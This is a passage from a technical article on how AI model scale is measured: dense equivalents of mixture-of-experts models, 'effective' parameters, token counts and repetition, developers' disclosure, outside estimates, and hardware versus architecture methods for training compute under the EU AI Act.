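In training also, the memory for parameters and the work of updating them grow with the total parameter count rather than the active count, so two runs with equal FLOP can take different amounts of chip time. In an early version of their software, Tao and colleagues found that adding experts slowed training even though the useful arithmetic per token barely changed.

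### The search for a dense equivalent

To compare a mixture-of-experts model with dense models, we need to estimate the size of the dense model that would perform equally well. The most extensive attempt is *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), for which Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They measured "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. If both models train on the same amount of text, this ratio is roughly the parameter count of the equivalent dense model divided by the active parameter count of the mixture-of-experts model.

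Leverage rose as models used a smaller share of their experts. At every budget in that experiment, from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the sparsest design, which used 0.8% of its experts, had the lowest loss. Leverage also rose with the training budget, so the same design can equal a larger multiple of its active size when trained with more compute. Clark and colleagues reported in 2022 that the advantage faded at larger scale. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to a fixed training set that left the mixture-of-experts models with too little text.

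They then tested their formula, which implied a leverage of more than 7 for a model called Ling-mini-beta, by training it and a dense model about seven times its active size on the same trillion tokens. The two models had similar final losses, which differed by about 0.01, and similar average benchmark scores, at 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model. Their scores on individual tests differed much more. The dense model scored 48.0 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 35.7 for Ling-mini-beta, but on one programming test it scored 35.4, compared with 51.8 for Ling-mini-beta.

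Simpler conversion rules do worse. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) multiplies the expert parameters by the square root of the fraction in use, and justifies this by intuition. When experts hold nearly all the parameters, the result is roughly the geometric mean of the two counts, the square root of total times active. Tian and colleagues supply two cases to check it against, in billions of parameters:

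| Model | Total | Active | Dense model it matched | Match ÷ active | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 | 2.8 | 7 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 | 0.855 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

The geometric mean is close for the first model and more than a third too low for the second. No fixed multiple of the active count fits both models, either.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena infer effective size from losses instead. In one published pair trained with equal compute, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters reached a loss of 2.12, against 2.34 for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. They convert the difference using Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law, in which loss is inversely proportional to size raised to the power 0.076, and conclude that a dense model would need 3.7 times the parameters to match the mixture-of-experts model. The method is fragile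 because the exponent is so small that a 1% change in the ratio of losses changes the answer by 14%, and because the 2020 law sets no lower limit on loss.

Even carefully fitted formulas predict less accurately outside the range of their data. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) added a sparsity term to the scaling law and explained 99% of the variation in the runs used for fitting, but only 68% in held-out runs with 98% sparsity. Many large models are now about that sparse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 1.6% of its routed experts per token, and Kimi K2.5 uses 2.1%.

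The equivalent also depends on the training data and the task. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same text, so their advantage should shrink where fresh text is scarce. For factual recall, total parameters matter more than active ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested open models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. This is plausible, since a model has to store an obscure fact and cannot work it out. Research summarised in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) similarly found that extra experts help most on tasks that rely on memorisation and less on complex reasoning.

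*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), based on more than 280 runs, finds that when memory and training compute are both fixed, a mixture-of-experts model can outperform a dense model with the same total number of parameters, even though the dense model uses all of them for every token. The mixture-of-experts model needs less compute per token, so it can train on more text within the same compute budget.

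A formula such as Tian and colleagues' is useful for planning models similar to the ones they trained. When comparing models from developers who use different data and designs, it is better to report both total and active parameters than to combine them into one number.

Recital 98 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, treats models with "at least a billion" parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, but doesn't specify whether to count total or active parameters. Ling-mini-beta meets the parameter threshold only if total parameters are counted. The Commission's guidelines avoid this ambiguity by using compute, and at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, Ling-mini-beta is far below their threshold of 10²³.

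### "Effective" parameters

Some small models are named for a third count. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* says that the "E" in E2B and E4B stands for "effective" parameters. Running E2B in the standard way loads more than 5 billion parameters. This falls to 1.91 billion if the software skips the parameters for images and sound and keeps one large group, the per-layer embeddings, outside the model's working memory. The name therefore describes a text-only configuration with part of the model in slower storage.

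Per-layer embeddings are extra lookup tables that supply a small vector for each token at every layer, not only at the input. A device can fetch the few rows it needs and leave the rest in storage. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* lists raw counts of 5 billion and 8 billion parameters for the two models, which can run in as little as 2 and 3 gigabytes of memory respectively. At 16 bits each, the smaller model's 1.91 billion effective parameters would take 3.8 gigabytes, so running it in 2 gigabytes must also require lower precision.

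Google kept the naming for Gemma 4. According to *Primers • Gemma 4*, an online guide, the newer E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion with embeddings. Google estimates that loading it at 16 bits takes 11.4 gigabytes of memory, including a 20% allowance for overhead. By the same method, a model with 2.3 billion total parameters would need about 5 gigabytes.

The effective count is still the better one for estimating training compute, because the lookups take little arithmetic. E2B is a dense model, so someone could reasonably put its total of 5.1 billion parameters into the Commission's formula and get more than twice the right answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka says it would be interesting to compare E2B with ordinary models of 2.3 and 5.1 billion parameters. Without such a comparison, a buyer can't tell from either number which class E2B belongs to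 in capability.

Other researchers use "effective" for a number larger than the stored parameter count. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same block several times. The effective size of these models includes the block once for every pass.

### Extra modules and lower precision

A published total may also leave out parts of the download. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead with an extra module, which can speed up generation but isn't needed to run the main model. The module is essentially one more layer with its own experts, so by the layer sizes above it adds about 12 billion stored parameters, or just under 2%. Tao and colleagues list such modules, embeddings and image-processing components among the items that developers count inconsistently.

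The memory a model takes up depends on precision as well as parameter count. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so DeepSeek-V3 needs 1,342 gigabytes. (*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* gives 1,250, because it uses binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.) At 8 bits it needs half as much. Google's estimates for three Gemma 4 models, in gigabytes, show how far precision can change a ranking:

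| Precision | E4B | 26B A4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.9 | 57.7 | 69.9 |
| 8 bits | 8.9 | 28.8 | 34.9 |
| 4 bits | 4.5 | 14.4 | 17.5 |

The 31-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs slightly less memory than E4B at 16 bits. Anyone who estimated its parameter count from the 4-bit file size, assuming two bytes per parameter, would get about 8 billion. Precision does not affect a training compute total in the same way, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8 bits or 32.

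### A model "20x its size"

Google's *Gemma 4* announcement (2026) states that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size" on Arena AI's text leaderboard, where people vote between models' answers. Among open models, the dense 31B ranked third and the 26B A4B sixth. The announcement does not name the larger models or define size. For the 31B, size must mean total parameters, because a model 20 times as large would have 620 billion, and no model in Tao and colleagues' list has more than 104 billion active parameters.

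A model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions would fit the claim. The table shows how many times larger it is than each Gemma model:

| Measure | Compared with Gemma 4 31B | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 22 | 27 |
| Active parameters | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Memory, both at 16 bits | 22 | 27 |
| Memory, larger model at 8 bits and Gemma at 16 | 11 | 13 |

The claim is fair about memory, which matters to anyone who wants to run a model on one computer. It is wrong about computation for the 31B, which performs nearly as much arithmetic per token as the larger model. It is closer to correct for the 26B A4B, which has about a tenth of the larger model's active parameters, though not a twentieth. A leaderboard based on preferred answers is also a poor test of obscure factual knowledge, where Li's results suggest that the larger model's higher total parameter count would help.

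DeepSeek made the opposite choice in its own report. It described Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 outperformed on many tests, as having 11 times V3's activated parameters. But V3 has 1.7 times as many total parameters as Llama. Their memory requirements are fairly close, at 671 gigabytes for V3 in 8-bit form and 810 for Llama at 16 bits.

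## Token counts that are ambiguous or undisclosed

The 6ND rule estimates training compute by multiplying parameters (N) by training tokens (D) and by six, so a given percentage error in D distorts the estimate as much as the same error in N. A reported count of 15 trillion tokens depends on how the tokenizer split the text, how many times the developer repeated the same text, and which stages of training the developer included. For most of the strongest models, developers don't disclose a token count.

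### One text, two vocabularies

Meta enlarged its tokenizer's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to about 128,000 in Llama 3. A larger vocabulary can include longer pieces of text, so the same passage is split into fewer tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.17 characters per token for the old tokenizer and 3.94 for the new one on the same sample of English.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 59 trillion characters if all the text compresses like that sample. The Llama 2 tokenizer would have split the same text into 18.6 trillion tokens, 24% more. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so Meta's training text grew 7.5-fold between the two generations when measured in tokens and 9.3-fold when measured in characters. The real character ratio is probably somewhat different, because the training text also includes code and other languages, and a tokenizer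 fitted mostly to English can break other scripts into much smaller fragments.

Token counts are the right measure for estimating compute, because the computer repeats its arithmetic for every token. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model needs about 15% less compute to process a given text than it would with Llama 2's smaller vocabulary. It processes 20% fewer tokens, but its larger output head adds some arithmetic to each. Characters or bytes are better for estimating how much text a model has learned from.

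The tokenizer also affects the loss, which is an average per token. A long token is harder to guess than a short one, so a model with long tokens can have a higher loss and still predict the text better. Researchers get around this by converting the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts natural logarithms into bits, and the second factor converts the loss per token into a loss per byte of the original text. The number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer, and each English letter takes one byte in UTF-8. A model with a loss of 1.80 per token therefore scores 0.82 bits per byte with Llama 2's tokenizer and 0.66 with Llama 3's. A model using Llama 3's tokenizer would score 0.82 with a loss of 2.24 per token. The constants in a scaling law also depend on the tokenizer, so DeepMind's estimate of 1.69 for the lowest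 possible loss applies only to its own tokenizer and text.

Bits per byte works only for comparing models on the same text. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so a model's score on Chinese text is not comparable to its score on English text.

### Unique tokens and tokens seen

A developer that runs short of text can train on the same text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Model G, one of the unnamed models in the European Commission's annex, has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. The annex applies the 6ND rule to the 10 trillion tokens and gets 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. Counting only the 61 billion unique tokens would give 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundredth of the threshold.

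When a model trains on the same data more than once, the correct token count for estimating compute includes every repetition, because the computer does the same work on the hundredth reading of a page as on the first. The guidelines define D as the total number of tokens "used for training", which could mean either this count or the number of tokens in the dataset. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, avoids the ambiguity by making the number of epochs (passes through the data) a separate factor in the formula.

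Repeated text teaches the model less each time. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with different amounts of repetition. They found that up to four epochs were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that the benefit of further passes eventually fell to nothing. Their fitted formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is

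D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. For Model G's 61 billion unique tokens it gives:

| Epochs | Tokens seen | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 billion | 61 billion |
| 4 | 244 billion | 227 billion |
| 16 | 976 billion | 646 billion |
| 40 | 2.4 trillion | 925 billion |
| 164 | 10 trillion | 1.0 trillion |

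By this estimate, Model G used the compute of a 10-trillion-token run but got the benefit of a 1-trillion-token one. It would look badly designed on a chart of capability against compute, though its developer may just have had little text to train on. The formula describes repeating a whole collection. A developer that repeats only its best sources might do better, and a single token total would not show this.

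Removing text from the training data can also improve a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits pruning, deduplication and curation for the strong benchmark results of the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B.

### Synthetic text and later stages

Qwen's 36 trillion tokens and DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion cover only pre-training. Qwen's count includes synthetic text. DeepSeek reports the later stages of V3's training in GPU-hours instead of tokens, with 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training. Together these are less than 5% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training, so leaving them out makes little difference for V3. The omission matters more for recent reasoning models, which go through far longer post-training and generate much of the text used in it.

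A developer may not know how much of its token count is synthetic. The European Commission lets developers ignore the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, reasoning that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Whether text is real or synthetic can affect how fast a model learns. According to the AI Index, mixing the two sometimes makes pre-training five to ten times faster, although the finished model is no better than one trained on only real text.

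### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The most systematic survey of disclosure is an annual index that scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. The average fell to 41 points out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had also rewritten many of the questions and made some stricter. Their results on the three numbers that describe a model's scale were:

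| Developer | Parameters | Amount of data | Compute of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | yes | yes | yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | yes | yes | no |
| AI21 Labs | yes | no | no |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | no | no | no |

The table makes Alibaba and DeepSeek look more secretive about compute than they are, because anyone can calculate their models' training compute from the parameter and token counts. For the companies in the last row, outsiders have neither the total nor the numbers needed to calculate it. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most.

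Some companies disclosed less than they had before. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was late with both the technical report for Gemini 2.5 and its model card, the short document that accompanies a release. Wan and colleagues found that model cards may list the kinds of input and output a model handles but generally leave out its size and architecture.

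Disclosure had not improved by the end of 2026. The AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of their largest models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at a timeline of the leading models and found none whose developer had reported its training compute. Nearly all of those from the past year lacked even an outside estimate.

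### Estimating a closed model from outside

When a developer publishes neither compute nor the numbers behind it, researchers work from whatever else is visible.

If a company reveals which chips it used, how many and for how long, an outsider can estimate training compute by assuming only the utilisation, the share of peak speed the chips achieved. Epoch AI considers 30% to 50% typical for large runs, so the assumption adds only a modest error. Missing details can add much more. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for one week on one chip but didn't report the numerical precision, which could change the compute estimate fourfold.

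Company accounts show how much a developer spent on computing. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Epoch AI matched it to the models each company released a quarter later. Spending limits how much compute a training run could have used, but it is a poor guide to how much the run did use. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, much of it on experiments.

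A model's speed can be used to estimate an upper limit on its active parameters, because a chip has to read them from memory to write a token. Eight Nvidia H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If they write 100 tokens per second for a single user, at one byte per parameter, the model has at most about 270 billion active parameters. An outsider has to guess the number of chips and the number of bytes per parameter, and some systems produce several tokens per reading. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used speeds and prices to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Speed also gives no information about D.

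Researchers can estimate a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then find the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks and, where it can, fits only models of similar efficiency. Image and video models lack standard benchmarks, so for these Epoch AI looked at users' preferences and the developers' computing resources instead.

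In at least one early case, outsiders correctly inferred undisclosed model sizes from benchmark scores. OpenAI once sold access to four models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without stating their sizes. In 2021 EleutherAI compared the models' test scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3, and matched Ada to the version with 350 million parameters and Babbage to the one with 1.3 billion. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of the vectors inside both models. A model's scores for tens of thousands of vocabulary items all come from one much shorter vector, so enough scores reveal how long that vector is. The widths were 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, the same as in the two GPT-3 models EleutherAI had picked. The comparison was unusually easy, however, because OpenAI had published scores for the same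 family of models. An outsider today has to compare models from different companies, which use different data and methods.

An estimate can also match a published total by coincidence. Epoch AI's documentation uses the architecture of the original 2017 transformer to estimate its size at about 213 million parameters, which matches the reported number. But the calculation contains two errors that nearly cancel. It uses an input width of 64 for the attention blocks instead of 1,024, which omits about 53 million parameters, and it counts three separate vocabulary tables instead of one shared table, which adds about 61 million.

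### How far the estimates can be off

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database with one of three confidence levels, which stand for 90% intervals:

| Label | True value within a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | reported directly, or only utilisation assumed |
| Likely | 10 | further details ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 | credible ranges for unreported time and hardware |

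Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the estimate rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. The central figure is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶, which extends far below and far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The "speculative" label may overstate the doubt about compute, since each label describes the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size.

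Errors in N and D multiply. Suppose an outsider estimates that a model has 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, each correct to within a factor of two. The 6ND rule gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.2 × 10²⁵, a factor of four either way. It reaches either end only if both estimates are off by a factor of two in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each factor of two is a 90% interval, the 90% interval for the product is a factor of about 2.7 either way.

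Errors in the estimates of parameter count (N) and training tokens (D) are often not independent. An outsider who doesn't know D may assume a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Estimated compute is then proportional to the square of N, so a twofold error in N becomes a fourfold error in compute.

### Missing points on a chart

By Ritchie's count, a widely used chart of training compute over time omits half of the models in its dataset because nobody can estimate their compute, and most of the omitted models are frontier models. Missing data also distorts trends. The AI Index shows the largest reported parameter counts staying near one trillion for three years, and attributes at least part of this plateau to missing data. It also finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but warns that it cannot fully substantiate this because the American developers have not reported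 their compute. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 includes only announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate.

How missing models affect a chart of capability against compute depends on why they are missing. If developers withhold figures only because a training run was large, the remaining points still give the right slope, but the line doesn't extend to the largest runs. If they withhold figures for models that are unusually good for their compute, perhaps to protect the method, the chart loses points above the line. When those models are also the largest, the slope comes out too shallow and added compute looks less useful than it is.

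Estimating the missing compute figures from benchmark scores is worse for this purpose, because it is circular. Suppose typical models need 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a developer with better methods gets there with 10²⁵. The benchmark method would assign its model 4 × 10²⁵, which hides the fourfold gain in efficiency and makes the relation between compute and capability look tighter than it is. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

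### Reasons for secrecy and the case for disclosure

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and details of its data, citing competition and safety. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google justify withholding some information on security grounds. They also suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies that have invested heavily in computing may see it as a competitive advantage. Companies that declined to take part in the index gave other reasons, such as being too busy.

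Competition is a better reason for withholding parameter and token counts than for withholding total training compute. Many combinations of parameters and tokens require the same compute, so a rival learns little about a model's design from the total alone. A rival who can estimate the parameter count from the model's speed and price learns more, because they could then work out the token count. IBM and Writer have shown that reporting compute is feasible, but they had less to lose by disclosing it. IBM spent an estimated $10 million in total on Granite 3 8B, including $2 million on the final pre-training run.

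The main argument for disclosure is that it would help forecast AI progress. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, written with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, Bachler (2026) asks how much of AI's recent progress came from more compute and how much from better methods. Progress that depends on compute could slow down because chip factories and power plants take years to build, while better methods face fewer such limits. Benchmark-based estimates cannot settle the question because they count better methods as extra compute. According to the article, companies already have the numbers and could publish them at once. Ritchie says companies need them for regulators anyway.

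Anthropic has partly disclosed its compute use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, but not the training compute of any one model. By early December, Anthropic had also said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them considerably less, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, a separate message on social media clarified that this included post-training. Another user pointed out that the claim covered "most" of the Claude models released that year, so the largest may have used more.

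## Two ways to calculate training compute

A developer can calculate a run's training compute from the model's design and token count, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Both methods describe the same operations, so their results should agree. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Each method involves several choices, some of which can double the total.

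### One run calculated twice

The AI company Reflection published enough detail about its model Beam to apply both methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method counts operations from these figures, most simply with the 6ND rule:

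6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware method uses a different formula, in which N is the number of chips instead of the number of parameters:

C = N × L × H × U

L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days and puts their peak at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s each. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly eight times the figure calculated from the architecture, so the estimate depends heavily on U.

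Reflection measured a utilisation of 21% when training ran steadily, and 18% on average once it included the slow periods after restarts. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that survived into the final model. The run had to recover from 103 interruptions, and for 1.7 days the cluster did other work. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an overall utilisation of 13.9%:

6,144 × (1.89 × 10⁶) × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.139 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

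This is within 9% of the architecture figure. Using the steady 21% for the whole 21.9 days would have given 5.5 × 10²⁴, which is 64% too high. Lost time does not always matter this much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours cut utilisation by only 1% in Meta's Llama 3 training.

The agreement between the two totals for Beam is weaker evidence than it looks, because Reflection uses the 6ND rule to calculate utilisation (U). It multiplies the tokens processed by six times the active parameters, then divides by the chips' peak. Both totals therefore leave out whatever the rule leaves out. The hardware figures still provide an independent ceiling, N × L × H, which the true number of operations cannot exceed.

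### Attention at long context

DeepSeek's figures for V3 show how much the attention comparisons left out of 6ND can matter, and that there are two ways to count them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. With 37 billion active parameters, the 6ND rule converts this to 342 trillion FLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek's own figures, which include attention, are higher:

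| Operations counted | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Utilisation | Whole pre-training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND only | 342 | 34.6% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| With half the attention grid | 385 | 38.9% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| With the full attention grid | 432 | 43.7% | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Comparing every token in a passage with every other token produces a square grid of results. A language model can look back only at earlier tokens, so it needs half of the grid. Counting half is closer to the work the chips do, because efficient software skips the rest, but one common convention counts the full grid.

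For Beam, attention added only about 2% to pre-training compute. Reflection packs several documents into each passage but stops the model from comparing tokens across documents, so the compute for attention depends on the length of the documents rather than the passage. Erben and colleagues give the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND rule and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a detailed count. They recommend a more detailed formula if most training moves to passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

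Omitting attention also distorts utilisation figures. Beam's reported utilisation fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it with a context of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% with 512,000. Part of this fall is probably an accounting effect, because the calculation includes the time spent on attention but omits the operations.

### Recomputing activations

The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and compute them again. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which adds 2 operations per parameter for each token. The chips then perform 8ND operations instead of 6ND, a third more, to train the same model.

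An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs 396 trillion operations a second. With full recomputation, only 297 trillion of those count towards training compute under the usual rules. The European Commission excludes recomputation from training compute. The *Issue Brief*, a set of measurement principles from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also excludes it. The Forum reasons that the extra operations save memory but do not make the model more capable.

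The architecture method automatically excludes recomputation, because 6ND does not count the second forward pass. In the hardware method, a developer must choose a utilisation figure that leaves it out. The Commission defines U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation", which could easily include every operation the chip performed. Reflection states that its figures exclude recomputation, though Beam's pre-training did not need it.

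### Four peak speeds for one chip

The H100 has several advertised peak speeds. It can perform more operations per second with smaller number formats, so Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit. According to Nvidia's datasheet (2024), such figures assume sparsity, and the speeds are half as high without it.

Sparsity here means that half the parameters in each small group are zero, so the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them. Epoch AI treats the sparse figures as relevant only to running finished models. The figures that apply to ordinary training are 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, as listed in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026).

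DeepSeek's utilisation figures imply that the H800 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100. The table applies each of the H100's peaks to V3's 2.664 million hours of pre-training, with DeepSeek's utilisation of 38.9%:

| Format | Sparsity | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Result for DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | no | 989 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16-bit | yes | 1,979 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8-bit | no | 1,979 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
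| 8-bit | yes | 3,958 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Only the first row is right, because DeepSeek measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. The other rows are easy mistakes to make, since DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, and Erben and colleagues advise using the peak for the format used in training. That advice works only if utilisation is measured against the same peak. Against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation was about 19%. The last row would put V3 above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, although the training run used little more than a third of that.

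The version of the chip also matters. Nvidia's datasheet lists a peak 16-bit speed for the PCIe version of the H100 that is 20% lower than the SXM version's. The chip-hours must cover the same stages of training as the token count. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, almost 5% more than pre-training alone took.

Chip makers usually count a multiply-and-add pair as two operations, so an H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s means about 495 trillion pairs a second. Counting each pair as one operation would lower V3's 6ND total to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and make its utilisation appear as 17% instead of 35%. Epoch AI doubles counts of pairs to match the chips' specifications, and warns that measuring tools can also miss some operations.

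### Assumed utilisation

Compute estimates can be far off when outsiders have to assume a utilisation figure. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's older guide cites about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Assuming 40% for both would overestimate GPT-3's compute by 60% and underestimate LaMDA's by about 30%.

Beam's utilization falls well outside these ranges once lost time is included. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the training duration, and assumed 40% utilization, would estimate 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the estimate based on the architecture and just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

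The Commission's annex assumes 50% utilisation for the two models whose compute it estimates from hardware. One of them, an image generator called Model B, took 200,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours to train. The annex estimates its training compute at about 10²³ FLOP, which is the guidelines' threshold for general-purpose models. At the annex's peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip, Model B exceeds the threshold only if its utilisation was above 46%.

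For these reasons, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, and the Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture method more precise. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any training technique and lets developers keep their designs private. But the hardware method cannot separate the operations of different techniques that share the same chips.

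### Should an 8-bit operation count the same?

The Commission, the Forum and Epoch AI all count operations equally, whatever their precision. The main argument is that lower precision reduces capability only slightly. Erben and colleagues write that a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%. Counting each 8-bit operation as half an operation would therefore make DeepSeek-V3's training effort look much smaller than its performance suggests. It would also require regulators to agree on a conversion rate for every number format.

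The argument against counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally is that the same total can take different amounts of chip time. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic but 3.5 million in 8-bit. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore double its reported compute without using more chip time. Part of any rise in training compute may reflect this change of format instead of more hardware. The Forum acknowledges that the underlying workload differs with precision.

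Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, makes sense for a threshold meant to track capability, at least down to 8 bits. DeepSeek's results don't show that this would hold for much smaller formats. Erben and colleagues don't count operations equally when they discuss BitNet, an experimental design that stores each weight in a single bit and replaces multiplications with additions. They suggest that its compute could be as low as 0.16ND, based on its energy use of 0.20 picojoules, compared with 7.66 for a multiplication and an addition at 16 bits. Removing every multiplication would only halve the number of operations, so an equal count could not fall below 3ND.

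### Tolerances of 30% and 5%

The Commission lets developers judge whether an estimate is within its 30% margin but requires them to document their assumptions. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring embeddings or the routers in a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's limit covers all uncertainty, including in forecasts made before training ends, whereas the Forum's covers only what a developer knowingly leaves out.

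The next table compares the errors described so far with the two limits.

| Source of error | Error, as a share of the reported figure | Under 5% | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention omitted, Beam | 2% | yes | yes |
| Attention omitted, Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | no | yes |
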